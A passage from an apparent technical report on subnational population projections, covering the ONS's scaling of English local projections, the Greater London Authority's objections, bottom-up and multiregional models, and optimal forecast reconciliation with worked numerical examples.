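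### England's 2022-based projections

The ONS's June 2025 projections combine full local projections with repeated scaling. They start from the estimated population of each English local authority in mid-2022 and run to mid-2047. The ONS first sets aside members of the armed forces and prisoners, who do not age in place as other residents do because new recruits and inmates replace those who leave. It holds the number of people at each age in these groups constant and projects everyone else by the cohort-component method.

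For births, the ONS compares each authority's fertility with England's. Suppose women aged 30 in a district averaged 0.12 births each per year over five years, while the figure for England was 0.10. The district's differential is 0.12 ÷ 0.10 = 1.2. If the national projection assumes a rate of 0.09 in some future year, the district's rate is 1.2 × 0.09 = 0.108, and 1,000 women aged 30 would have 108 babies. The ONS then scales the local figures to match the national projection. If mothers aged 30 have 36,400 babies across all authorities but 36,000 in the national projection, it multiplies every authority's figure by 36,000 ÷ 36,400, or about 0.989, which reduces this district's births to about 107. It calculates a separate factor for each combination of the mother's age and the baby's sex.

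The local births need scaling even though the local rates come from the national rate. The differentials between local and national rates describe past years, and people keep moving between high- and low-fertility areas. If a larger share of women now live in high-fertility districts, the local births will sum to more than the national figure.

Deaths follow the same steps, with a differential for each age and sex. Small numbers can produce extreme rates, so the ONS caps local fertility and mortality at five times the national rate and replaces zeros with the national rate. For the Isles of Scilly, it uses national fertility and mortality rates throughout.

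The ONS treats the three kinds of migration separately. For moves within England, it projects flows between pairs of authorities, which cancel out across the country and so need no scaling. For moves to and from Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, it averages the flows of the past five years and scales them to the national projection. For international arrivals, it starts from a five-year average and scales it to the national projection by age and sex in every projected year. If projected national immigration is higher than the sum of the local averages, every authority's arrivals rise.

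After adding back the armed forces and prisoners, the ONS scales the whole local population once more, by age and sex, and uses the result as the starting point for the next year. Both calculations begin with the same people, and the ONS has already scaled births, deaths and external migration. But the ONS explains that the national and local models process events in a different order and apply fertility and mortality rates differently, so their results can still differ. For example, if one model recorded a death at the person's age in July and the other at the age the person would have reached by the following July, total deaths could be equal, but each age group would still be slightly off.

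The final factor changes the population without anyone being born, dying or moving. In the earlier example, a final factor of 0.998 for age 31 would reduce the district's year-end number of women that age from 1,014 to 1,012. In *Sub-national projection methods for Scotland and Scottish areas*, Rees, Wohland and colleagues (2015) point out that after any scaling, the birth, death and migration rates used in the projection may no longer match those implied by the results, so demographers would have to adjust the rates too.

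The ONS uses fixed shares to project the population of health service areas whose boundaries cut across authorities. It calculates what proportion of an authority's people of each age and sex lived in each part in the base year, and applies that proportion to every later projection. In effect, it assumes that a new housing estate in one part of an authority raises the population in the other parts too.

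### Changing the total or changing the shares

In the lead version of these projections, England's population grows from 57.1 million in mid-2022 to 60.8 million in mid-2032, according to the ONS. All but seven of the 309 authorities grow. Tower Hamlets, in east London, grows fastest, by 20.4%, while Gosport, on the south coast, shrinks by 2.1%.

The ONS first intended to use a different national projection as its lead version. Statistics released in May 2025 showed that net migration to the UK had halved in a year, so that projection was too high in the short term. *The potential future direction of local population change* (Robards, 2025) explains that the ONS therefore switched to one with a steeper early fall in migration and used it for the local figures too. The ONS thus kept the national and local projections consistent by changing the total it divided among local areas.

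Other versions of the projection change either the national total or the local shares, so the effect of each can be seen separately. Long-term net migration to England is 306,600 people a year in the lead version, 476,500 in the high-migration version and 108,500 in the low-migration version, and the ONS keeps the same local pattern in all three. Another version averages ten years of local migration instead of five and keeps the national total of the original projection. A council can compare this with the five-year version, which has the same total, to see how far its own figure depends on the choice of years.

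### Rescaling without a new local projection

The 2024-based national projection cut long-term net migration to the UK from 340,000 people a year to 230,000, according to the ONS. The stopgap dataset of August 2026 carries the new national trend over to local areas by scaling alone. For each authority, it takes the estimated number of people of each age and sex in mid-2025 and multiplies it by the national change for that age and sex:

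$$
P_{\text{local}}(t) = P_{\text{local}}(2025) \times \frac{P_{\text{England}}(t)}{P_{\text{England}}(2025)}.
$$

This is the constant-share rule applied to one age and sex at a time. Until 2050, each authority keeps its 2025 share of England's 5-year-old boys, its 2025 share of England's 15-year-old boys, and so on. Its share of the total population can still change because England's age groups grow at different rates.

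The rule does not follow people as they grow older. Suppose a district has 1,200 boys aged 5 and 900 aged 15, because young families have just moved into new houses. By 2035 the 1,200 boys will be 15. But if the number of 15-year-old boys in England falls by 5% by then, the rule reduces the district's 900 by 5% to 855, and a council that used this figure to plan secondary schools could build far too few places. The rule suits a university town better, because new students replace those who leave and the town's share of 20-year-olds stays about the same.

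The ONS recommends the dataset for rough analysis by users who want a recent starting point and are content with national trends. It advises against using the dataset for areas that differ from the national pattern or for long-term decisions about resources. For those decisions, it recommends waiting for the next official local projections, which it plans to publish in 2028.

### London's objections

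On 1 August 2025, the Greater London Authority (GLA), London's regional government, said it could not generally recommend using the June 2025 projections in London (Corr, 2025, *ONS 2022-based Subnational Projections*). One of its main complaints was about scaling.

Scaling to the national projection raised international arrivals in every authority by the same proportion, so authorities with the most arrivals, such as London boroughs and cities with large universities, gained the most people. But many of these arrivals are students who soon go home or move elsewhere in the UK, so places with large inflows usually have large outflows too. Scaling changes the international flows but not the rates of moving within England.

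Suppose 12,000 people arrive in a borough from abroad each year, 5,000 leave for other countries, and the borough loses a net 7,000 to the rest of England, so migration leaves its population unchanged. If scaling raises arrivals by 20% and the other flows stay the same, the borough gains 2,400 people in the first year. A rural district with 500 arrivals gains 100. Departures rise later, but only because more people live in the borough. If a tenth of residents leave each year, about 240 of the extra 2,400 leave in the following year, whereas most students on a one-year course would have left by then. Corr describes the rise in departures as a secondary effect, much smaller than the rise in arrivals.

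Scaling can also lower local projections. The national total in the 2016-based projections reflected an assumed fall in net migration, and projected growth dropped sharply in authorities with many migrants.

Corr's other main complaint is about the past estimates. Between censuses, the ONS estimates each authority's population by adding births and arrivals and subtracting deaths and departures. When the 2021 census did not match these estimates, the ONS revised them for the previous decade, mostly by correcting migration. It recorded the rest of the gap as "unattributable population change". This averaged −4,016 people a year in Camden, in inner London, and +2,612 a year in Ealing, in west London. A projection based on births, deaths and migration leaves this adjustment out. If the ONS has overestimated Camden's past migration, the projection carries the mistake forward.

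Scaling local figures to the national total cannot correct errors that place people in the wrong area, because these errors nearly cancel across the country. For example, counting some Ealing residents in Camden leaves the national total unchanged. For England as a whole, the unattributable change was only 18,303 people, according to the ONS.

To measure the effects, the GLA built a model that imitated the ONS method. Corr compared the results with a baseline that used no scaling and treated unattributable change as international migration. With the unadjusted estimates and scaling to the original national projection, Camden had 50,000 more people than in the baseline by 2047. In Ealing, the two effects partly cancelled and the difference was less than 10,000. With the national projection that the ONS now prefers, the difference was only 400.

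The 50 thousand is therefore the difference between two runs of the GLA's model, and it depends on the baseline. The ONS calls the change unattributable because its cause is unknown. If some of Camden's gap came from a 2011 count that was too high, rather than from migration, the baseline would project too few people.

The GLA also found signs of a separate mistake in the rates for moves within England. The departure rate for people who turn 19 during the year should be the number who leave divided by the number of 18-year-olds at the start of the year. The GLA could reproduce the ONS's results closely only by dividing by the number of 19-year-olds at the end. In areas where thousands of students arrive at 18, that denominator is much too large, which makes the departure rate too low. Corr infers this mistake from the published results and presents it as likely, not established.

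Early figures support the GLA on Camden. The ONS projected 237,184 people there in mid-2024, two years into the projection, which is 9% more than its first estimate of 216,943. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from scaling. The estimate is also provisional, and Nomis' *New 2025 estimates for England, Wales and Scotland* (2026) reports that revised figures for mid-2022 to mid-2024 were published in July 2026.

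The GLA has an interest in the dispute because it makes rival projections. *GLA 2024-based population projections* (Corr, 2025) describes them as a key part of the evidence for the next London Plan, the city's planning strategy. The GLA released the final set, with low, central and high versions, on 21 August 2026 (GLA, *Trend-based population projections*). The central version averages 13 years of migration, while the ONS mostly uses five. The GLA's model can also scale its results to the national projection. In an independent review, the Centre for Population Change found that a fully scaled run matched the ONS's national figures for England almost perfectly. The GLA therefore objects to the results of scaling in particular places, not to the calculation itself.

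### The ONS's reasons and its record

The ONS acknowledges that scaling can cause a sudden step between recent local trends and the projection. It bases long-term national migration on a much longer run of data than the five years used for most local trends, so it expects the levels to differ. It scales anyway for consistency, because using one method and one national total lets users compare any two authorities and add up any group of them.

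Funding is also a practical reason for consistency. Rees and colleagues call agreement between local and national projections "desirable, though not essential". They report that disagreements over federal funding followed when German states made independent projections. But Corr points out that distorted local shares also cause funding problems, and making the projections add up does not prevent this.

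The ONS did not adjust for unattributable change because the same errors may not recur after the 2021 census. This is reasonable if the change came from one-off problems, but if it came from a lasting fault in how the ONS measures migration in areas with many students, projections without an adjustment will repeat the error.

On the day it released the projections, the ONS published a report comparing its four previous sets, with base years from 2012 to 2018, with estimates for 2021 based on the new census. All four had projected too many people for both England and London. The average error for London boroughs, ignoring direction, reached 7.5% in the 2014-based set. For other types of authority, it was between 2% and 3% in every set. Errors were also larger for local authorities than for counties, and smallest for regions.

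In many of the authorities with the largest errors, the census had corrected the population estimates by a similar amount in the same direction. Much of the error therefore came from the estimates the ONS started with and used to measure trends. In Camden, Sheffield and West Northamptonshire, unattributable change was the largest part of the error. This supports the GLA's complaint about the past estimates.

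The evidence on scaling is less clear. Scaling passes national errors on to every area. The first three sets of projections had too many births for England, and scaling spread the excess over all authorities. But scaling can also reduce local errors. In the 2016-based set, it lowered the projected growth of places with many migrants. London's projection was still too high, but it would probably have been even higher without scaling.

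The published figures don't show how much scaling adds to or removes from the local errors. The ONS scaled all six versions of its 2022-based projections to a national total, so no version shows what the local trends alone would produce. Corr asks the ONS to test its methods in this way and publish the results. Corr also asks for national projections with migration closer to recent levels, so that scaling would change the local trends less.

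## When is it better to build the total from the parts?

A bottom-up projection adds up the local projections to get the national figure, so it needs no scaling. It works well when areas grow at different rates for lasting reasons and have enough people and data to show those differences. It works badly when local trends are mostly noise, or when every local projection contains the same mistake.

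### One projection for each area

The demographer runs the cohort-component method for each area, using that area's starting population and rates. National births, deaths and migration are the sums of the local figures.

Forecasters who build the total from the parts can use local knowledge directly. The Australian company .id makes forecasts with local councils, and its article *Which way is up?* lists housing development, available land and household size among the things its forecasters study. This work takes so long that not every forecaster is willing or able to do it.

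Some bottom-up projections still rely on national assumptions. The method in *Demographic Forecasts Using the Game Theory* projects the smallest areas and adds them up to get the larger ones, but it bases each area's future rates on the projected national trend and the area's past differences from the nation.

*Report on methods for demographic projections at multiple levels of aggregation* (Skirbekk, Prommer and colleagues, 2007) cites a survey of European statistical offices in which most regional projections were consistent with the national ones. Bottom-up and mixed methods were common.

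### Moves that cancel by construction

A multiregional model avoids the migration mismatch described earlier by projecting flows between pairs of regions, which it sets out in an origin–destination table.

Suppose a country has three regions: City with 1,000,000 people, Coast with 600,000 and Hills with 400,000. Each year City loses 2% of its residents to Coast and 1% to Hills, Coast loses 3% to City and 1% to Hills, and Hills loses 4% to City and 2% to Coast. The table gives the moves in thousands of people.

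| From | To City | To Coast | To Hills | All departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | – | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coast | 18 | – | 6 | 24 |
| Hills | 16 | 8 | – | 24 |
| All arrivals | 34 | 28 | 16 | 78 |
| Net gain | +4 | +4 | −8 | 0 |

Each move appears in one cell, which counts once in a row of departures and once in a column of arrivals. Both therefore sum to 78 thousand, and the net gains sum to zero whatever the rates are. The same calculation in matrix form is

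$$
\begin{bmatrix} 1{,}004 \\ 604 \\ 392 \end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix} 0.97 & 0.03 & 0.04 \\ 0.02 & 0.96 & 0.02 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.94 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} 1{,}000 \\ 600 \\ 400 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The first column shows where City's residents live a year later: 97% are still in City, 2% are in Coast and 1% are in Hills. Every column sums to one, so these moves don't change the total population. A full model has such a matrix for each age and sex, with columns that sum to slightly less than one because some people die or emigrate.

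If births and immigration raised City's population to 1,500 thousand while the other regions stayed the same, constant net migration rates would raise City's gain from 4 to 6 thousand, and the regional gains and losses would no longer sum to zero. In the multiregional model, 45 thousand people would leave City and 34 thousand would still arrive, so City would lose 11 thousand. Coast would gain 14 thousand and Hills would lose 3 thousand, so migration between the regions would not change the total.

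City's net migration changes sign because City now has more residents who could leave. Wiśniowski and Raymer (2025) object in *Multiregional Population Forecasting* that net migration rates divide by the wrong population. The people who might move to City live in Coast and Hills, so City's own size is a poor guide to how many will arrive.

A simpler alternative, the migrant pool model, needs only a departure rate for each region and a fixed share of all movers for each destination. For a country with 300 districts, that is 600 figures for each age and sex, compared with 89,700 for a full table. In the example, 78 thousand people enter the pool and City receives 34/78 of them, or 43.6%. The moves still cancel, but the model sends some people straight back to the region they left, including 13 thousand of the 30 thousand who leave City. According to Skirbekk and colleagues, the US Census Bureau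 used this method for states in the 1960s and 1970s.

The geographer Andrei Rogers introduced the multiregional model in 1966, and IIASA used it in a 17-country migration study that began in 1976. Wiśniowski and Raymer argue that national statistical offices still use it too little after fifty years of development.

### What a bottom-up projection preserves

In the compound growth example, a bottom-up projection keeps the regional figures for A and B and adds them to get the national projection. B therefore keeps the 41 thousand people that scaling would remove, and the national total reflects A's faster growth.

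The projected births, deaths and moves also account for the whole change in each area's population. A planner who asks why a district grows by 500 people can trace the growth to assumptions about that district, with no final scaling factor to explain.

These advantages depend on the local trends lasting. If A's growth comes from one large housing estate, the bottom-up projection extends a temporary boom for 30 years, and there is no separate national projection to expose the mistake.

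### Noise, shared errors and cost

Trends are hard to see in small populations. If 1% of people die each year, a district of 1,000 people averages 10 deaths, but chance typically moves the number by about three in either direction, or roughly 30%. A district of 100,000 averages 1,000 deaths, and chance typically moves that number by about 3%.

Forecast errors also tend to be larger for smaller areas. In the demographer Jeff Tayman's summary of American evidence, forecasts five years ahead have an average error of about 3% for states and 9% for census tracts, which have between 2,500 and 8,000 people. Thirty years ahead, the average errors are 18% and 54%. Errors stop falling once areas reach a certain size, but Wilson and colleagues report that they rise rapidly when the population falls below about 10,000.

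Adding the areas together cancels much of this error if the areas' errors are unrelated. Suppose 100 districts of 10,000 people each have a typical error of 10%, or 1,000 people. Some projections are too high and others too low, so the typical error in the total is only $\sqrt{100} \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$ people, or 1%. But if every district also uses a fertility rate that makes its population 3% too large, the total is 3% too large, however many districts there are. How much error remains in the total therefore depends on how closely the areas' errors are correlated, which the section on uncertainty covers.

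Noise in district growth rates can also bias the total. Suppose all 100 districts have constant populations, but chance makes half appear to grow by 1% a year and the other half appear to shrink by 1%. The errors cancel in the first year. After 30 years of compounding, the projections for the first half are 34.8% too high and those for the second half only 26.0% too low, so the total is 4.4% too high. Consistent with this, Smith (1997) notes in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models* that projections based on constant percentage growth have large errors and a strong upward bias for places that have recently grown quickly.

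Good local data are expensive and sometimes do not exist. *Probabilistic population forecasts for small regions* (Goes and Engelhardt, 2026) forecasts the populations of 13 districts and cities in Bavaria, Germany, each with about 40,000 to 150,000 people. The state's statistical office stopped releasing local death counts by five-year age group after 2017 because of data protection rules. It could supply migration data in the same detail only from 2011. Elsewhere, boundary changes cut time series short, and many combinations of age, sex and place have no births or deaths.

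Where data are scarce, demographers often use the Hamilton–Perry method, which needs only two censuses. If a town had 1,000 people in their twenties in 2010 and 1,150 in their thirties in 2020, the ratio is 1.15. If the same town had 900 people in their twenties in 2020, the method projects 1,035 in their thirties in 2030. The ratio combines deaths and migration, so demographers cannot adjust them separately.

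Tests of this method suggest that detailed projections work better when they are made to fit a fixed total. Wilson and colleagues describe studies of US census tracts and Australian local areas in which forecasts by age group were more accurate when researchers adjusted them to match a simple extrapolation of each area's total population. In another test, on counties in Washington State and census tracts in New Mexico, the best results came from changing the local ratios in step with a separate forecast for a larger region, rather than from using local data alone.

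Finally, the sum may contradict the official national projection. A council or ministry that must use the official figure then has two national totals, even if the local work is good. .id notes that forecasters often scale bottom-up results to the top-down figure at the end, mostly for consistency and to avoid confusion. But scaling alters the local trends that were the reason for building the total from the parts.

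### The 1995 debate on detail

In a 1995 special issue of *Mathematical Population Studies* on whether complex projection models forecast better than simple ones, Ronald Lee, Lawrence Carter and Shripad Tuljapurkar asked whether forecasters need to break a population down. They argued that if only the total matters, forecasters can project it directly and divide it afterwards. They suggested that detail can hide regularities in the total and distract from long-term trends, expected structural changes and environmental limits to growth.

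If a valley has room for only 50,000 people, the history of its total population may show growth slowing as it fills up, while separate trends for births, deaths and migration at each age may show no such limit. Abel, Bijak and Raymer (2010) forecast a total directly in *A comparison of official population projections with Bayesian time series forecasts*. They fitted models to the population of England and Wales from 1841 to 2007 and used them to forecast the total to 2033.

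Another contributor to the special issue, John Long, compared US Census Bureau projections with simple extrapolations at constant growth rates. He found no consistent difference in accuracy for total population, but concluded that the cohort-component method was better for age groups. This makes sense because most of the people who will be 15 to 19 in ten years are already in the population, aged 5 to 9.

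Smith shared the doubts about detail, particularly for states and local areas, where migration is the most volatile component of population change. He thought detailed records of past migration could not make up for the difficulty of predicting how migration rates would change. He also objected that Long's simple model for age groups was a weak competitor because it extrapolated each group's growth from a single year, and he proposed testing the Hamilton–Perry method instead.

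For total population, Smith reviewed eight studies that compared cohort-component projections with other methods. Six found complex models no more accurate than simpler ones. The largest, by Smith and Terry Sincich, covered projections for US states with starting dates from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s. Differences between methods were small and statistically insignificant in almost every comparison. A study by Michael Stoto found that projections using constant growth rates were at least as accurate as United Nations projections for 24 regions of the world.

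Only Nathan Keyfitz found the complex method more accurate. The United Nations' late-1950s projections for countries were more accurate than an extrapolation of growth between 1950 and 1955. Much of the advantage disappeared when Keyfitz extrapolated the projected growth rates for 1955 to 1960 instead of the past rates. The eighth study compared the cohort-component method with a model that also used economic variables, and their errors were almost equal.

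Smith's conclusion covers forecasts of total population 5 to 20 years ahead. Later work extends it a little. Wilson and colleagues describe a test on 2,482 US counties in which simple methods had similar average errors after 10 and 20 years, but constant percentage growth had by far the largest average error after 30 years.

These studies mostly compare two methods for the same area, so they cannot show whether a sum of regional forecasts is better than a direct national forecast. They also do not test whether a multiregional model improves the distribution of people between regions. Wiśniowski and Raymer argue that such models are more accurate and less biased than models that treat each region alone. Shang and Hyndman's work on Japan's prefectures, covered in a later section, compares summed and direct forecasts of death rates.

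### Models that cover several areas at once

Statisticians can reduce the noise in small areas without imposing a national total. One way is to use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which sets a starting range of plausible values for each area based on the other areas, then updates it with the area's own data. An area with little data therefore stays close to the average.

Suppose 200 women aged 30 in a district had 30 babies last year, a rate of 0.15, while similar districts average 0.10. If the model gives that average the weight of 300 women, the estimate is

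$$
\frac{30 + 0.10 \times 300}{200 + 300} = 0.12.
$$

A city with 20,000 women aged 30 and the same observed rate gets 0.149, because its own data outweigh the average.

Goes and Engelhardt used this kind of pooling for deaths in Bavaria. They fitted a joint model to data from 2000 to 2014 and forecast deaths in 2015 to 2017 by region and age group. The average error was 3.5 deaths for men and 3.6 for women, compared with 4.1 and 4.0 when they fitted a separate Lee–Carter model to each region. However, they forecast net migration for each region, so their method does not guarantee that moves between regions cancel out.

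Wiśniowski and Raymer combine pooling with an origin–destination table for Australia's eight states and territories. With 56 possible flows, 18 age groups and two sexes, the model needs 2,016 migration probabilities for each five-year period. The researchers had only six past observations of each, so they build the probabilities from patterns that many flows share, such as the ages of people who leave each state. They also assume that the flows in each direction between two states are related.

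The computer then simulates many possible futures. For each one it draws a full set of birth, death and migration rates, moves people between states and updates every state's population. Adding the eight states gives Australia's population in that future, so the state and national figures agree in every simulation. The model does not tie the sum to an official national projection. It also overestimated some of the moves between 2011 and 2016, and according to the paper, data quality and sparseness are likely to cause problems in areas smaller than states.

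Statistics Iceland decided against building its national projection from municipalities. According to its *Methodology of population projections based on hierarchical Bayesian models* (2023), the calculation would take a lot of computing, and the agency expected that filling in missing local values and adding up many uncertain series would make the estimates less certain.

The agency's published method instead projects the national population first, using Bayesian models of fertility, mortality and migration. It then models each municipality's population as a proportion of the national total, with a separate smooth curve over time for each place. The municipal figures therefore follow the national trend. But the method as described has no step that makes the proportions sum to exactly one, so the municipal figures would still need scaling to match the national total exactly.

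The preliminary local projections also use only the median national figure, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. The national model's median for 2073 was 467 thousand people, with a 90% chance of the population being between 412 and 525 thousand. A municipality with 10% of the population would have 46.7 thousand people at the median, but between 41.2 and 52.5 thousand across that range. Statistics Iceland acknowledges that its local ranges are too narrow for this reason, and lists a single model for both levels as future work.

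The national projection has since changed considerably. Statistics Iceland's *Population projections* (2025) gives a most likely population of 550 thousand in 2075, with a range of 450 to 700 thousand depending on migration. At the most likely figure, the same municipality, still with 10% of the population, would now be projected to have 55 thousand people, even if none of its own trends had changed.

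## How does optimal combination use forecasts from every level?

Optimal combination starts with a base forecast for every series at every level, then adjusts them all so that they add up, changing the least reliable ones most. In a top-down projection, by contrast, the local figures don't affect the national total, and a bottom-up projection has no separate national forecast.

### Balancing the national accounts

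Economists faced this problem before forecasters did, when measuring national income. Adding up what people and firms earn should give the same total as adding up what they spend, but the two totals come from different records and rarely match. In 1942 the economist Richard Stone and his colleagues proposed adjusting each figure according to its reliability. Suppose the income records give £100 billion with a typical error of £1 billion, and the spending records give £104 billion with a typical error of £2 billion. The error variances are the squares of the typical errors, 1 and 4. Weighting each figure in proportion to the inverse of its variance gives four-fifths of 100 plus one-fifth of 104, or £100.8 billion.

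Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues applied a similar idea to forecasts in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (2010), and acknowledged the resemblance to Stone's work. In 2019, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman developed it into the minimum-trace method (MinT). *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls MinT the state of the art for reconciling point forecasts, which give a single number for each series.

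### Two forecasts of the same population

In the compound growth example, the projections after 30 years are 2,695.7 thousand people for the nation, 1,811.4 thousand for region A and 1,000.0 thousand for region B. The forecaster has two forecasts of A's population, a direct forecast of 1,811.4 thousand and an indirect forecast of 1,695.7 thousand, which is the national projection minus B's. The nation and B also each have a direct and an indirect forecast. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024) use the terms "direct" and "indirect" in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* and credit them to earlier work by Hollyman and others.

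Suppose the typical errors are 60 thousand people for the nation, 80 thousand for A and 40 thousand for B, and that the errors are unrelated. The error variances are then 3,600, 6,400 and 1,600. The variance of a sum or difference of unrelated errors is the sum of their variances, so the indirect forecast of A has a variance of 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. Stone's rule gives the following (populations in thousands):

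| Series | Direct forecast | Its variance | Indirect forecast | Its variance | Weight on direct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2,695.7 | 3,600 | 2,811.4 | 8,000 | 69% | 2,731.6 |
| A | 1,811.4 | 6,400 | 1,695.7 | 5,200 | 45% | 1,747.5 |
| B | 1,000.0 | 1,600 | 884.3 | 10,000 | 86% | 984.0 |

The combined figures add up without any further step, apart from rounding in the last digit (all the results for this example use unrounded forecasts). B's figure barely changes because its own forecast is much better than the alternative. Li and colleagues generalise this view by deriving reconciliation as a way of combining forecasts, and they show that it gives the same result as MinT when both use the same estimate of the errors.

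### The general formula

With hundreds of areas, each series has many indirect forecasts, and working them out one at a time is impractical. Hyndman and colleagues treat the base forecasts as data in a regression:

$$
\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.
$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the column of base forecasts, **S** is the summing matrix, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds the unknown expected values of the most detailed series, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ holds the errors. The forecaster looks for the $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that makes the coherent set $\mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ as close as possible to the base forecasts, by minimising

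$$
(\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta})'\,\mathbf{W}^{-1}\,(\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta}).
$$

**W** is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Its diagonal entries are the error variances of each series, and its other entries measure how much the errors of two series move together. The inverse, $\mathbf{W}^{-1}$, gives more weight to reliable forecasts. When **W** is diagonal, the expression is the sum of squared changes, each divided by its variance. The prime means transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

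Setting the derivative with respect to $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ to zero gives $\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\mathbf{S}\,\tilde{\boldsymbol{\beta}} = \mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. Solving for $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\beta}}$ and multiplying by **S** to restore the totals gives the reconciled forecasts:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\,(\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\mathbf{S})^{-1}\,\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{y}}.
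$$

If every forecast is equally reliable, **W** drops out. For the two regions, the equations to solve are then

$$
2A + B = 2{,}695.7 + 1{,}811.4, \qquad A + 2B = 2{,}695.7 + 1{,}000.0.
$$

Their solution is 1,772.8 thousand for A and 961.4 thousand for B, so the nation has 2,734.3 thousand.

The same formula handles grouped structures, where each detailed figure counts towards several totals. The table shows the results, in millions, of applying equal weights to the nine invented forecasts for North and South from the start of the report.

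| Series | Base forecast | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10.60 | 10.63 |
| North | 4.20 | 4.18 |
| South | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| Women | 5.40 | 5.39 |
| Men | 5.25 | 5.24 |
| North women | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| North men | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| South women | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| South men | 3.15 | 3.19 |

The reconciled total is a weighted average of four totals from the base forecasts. The direct forecast of the total has a weight of four-ninths, the sum of the regional forecasts and the sum of the forecasts by sex have two-ninths each, and the sum of the detailed forecasts has one-ninth.

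### Minimum trace

In their 2019 paper, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman derive the same formula another way. Any linear method produces its detailed figures by multiplying the base forecasts by some matrix **G**, so that $\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{G}\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. In a bottom-up method, **G** picks out the detailed forecasts. The covariance matrix of the reconciled errors is $\mathbf{S}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}'\mathbf{S}'$, provided that $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{I}$, where **I** is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This condition means that the method doesn't change forecasts that already add up. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, which here is the sum of the error variances of all the series. They proved that, under this condition, the trace is smallest when $\mathbf{G} = (\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}$,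 which gives the regression solution.

The two routes originally used different matrices. Hyndman and colleagues needed the covariance of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, the difference between each forecast and its series' expected value. Expected values cannot be observed, and the 2019 paper showed that this matrix cannot be estimated from the regression. A forecaster can, however, measure errors against actual outcomes by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

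Wickramasuriya (2021) proves in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* that both matrices give the same reconciled forecasts. The matrices differ only by the randomness of the outcomes, which always add up. If an unforeseen factory brings 50 thousand people to A, the errors in the forecasts for A and for the nation both change by 50 thousand, but the gap between the national forecast and the sum of the forecasts for A and B stays the same.

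### The nearest coherent forecasts

The forecasts for the nation, A and B can be plotted as a single point in three-dimensional space. The points at which the nation equals A plus B form a plane. The base forecasts lie off this plane, and reconciliation moves them onto it. With equal weights, the reconciled forecasts are the point on the plane nearest to the base forecasts. With other weights, the forecaster first rescales the space to allow for the size and correlation of the forecast errors, then finds the nearest point. Mathematicians call such a move a projection. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast reconciliation*, used this geometry to bring many existing reconciliation methods into one framework.

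The projection has its own formula, which Girolimetto (2025), in *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation*, sets out beside the regression version:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}'\,(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}')^{-1}\,\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{y}}.
$$

Each row of **C** is one adding-up equation. The example has a single row, [1 −1 −1], which subtracts the forecasts for A and B from the national forecast. $\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the gap of −115.7 thousand people, and $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}'$ is the sum of the three variances, 11,600. The formula divides the gap in proportion to the variances. The national forecast rises by 3,600/11,600 of the gap, or 35.9 thousand. The forecast for A falls by 6,400/11,600, or 63.8 thousand, and the forecast for B falls by 1,600/11,600, or 16.0 thousand.

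### Top-down and bottom-up as limiting cases

Changing the variance of the national forecast turns optimal combination into either of the older approaches.

| Treatment of the national forecast | Variances (nation, A, B) | Nation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | infinite, 6,400, 1,600 | 2,811.4 | 1,811.4 | 1,000.0 |
| Some weight | 3,600, 6,400, 1,600 | 2,731.6 | 1,747.5 | 984.0 |
| Certain | 0, 6,400, 1,600 | 2,695.7 | 1,718.8 | 976.9 |
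| Certain, with local variances proportional to size | 0, 1,811.4, 1,000 | 2,695.7 | 1,736.8 | 958.9 |

If the national forecast has an enormous variance, it is adjusted to match the sum of the regional forecasts, which gives the bottom-up projection. If it has no variance, it stays fixed and the gap is divided among the regional forecasts, as in a top-down projection. The regression formula cannot be used in that case because **W** has no inverse, but the projection formula still works.

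The last row is ordinary scaling, which multiplies every region by the same factor. It is therefore optimal if the national total is certain, the local errors are unrelated, and their variances rise in proportion to population. Under that last condition, a region with 100 times as many people as another has a typical error ten times as large in people, but only a tenth as large in percentage terms. The American evidence described earlier suggests a much weaker link between population and percentage error. States have thousands of times as many people as census tracts, so the condition implies that their percentage errors would be about a fiftieth as large, but the average error in forecasts five years ahead is about a third as large. If the typical percentage error were the same for all areas, the variances would be proportional to the square of the population. A would then fall to 1,722.7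 thousand and B to 973.0 thousand, so scaling may take too many people from small areas.

### Unbiased forecasts and biased ones

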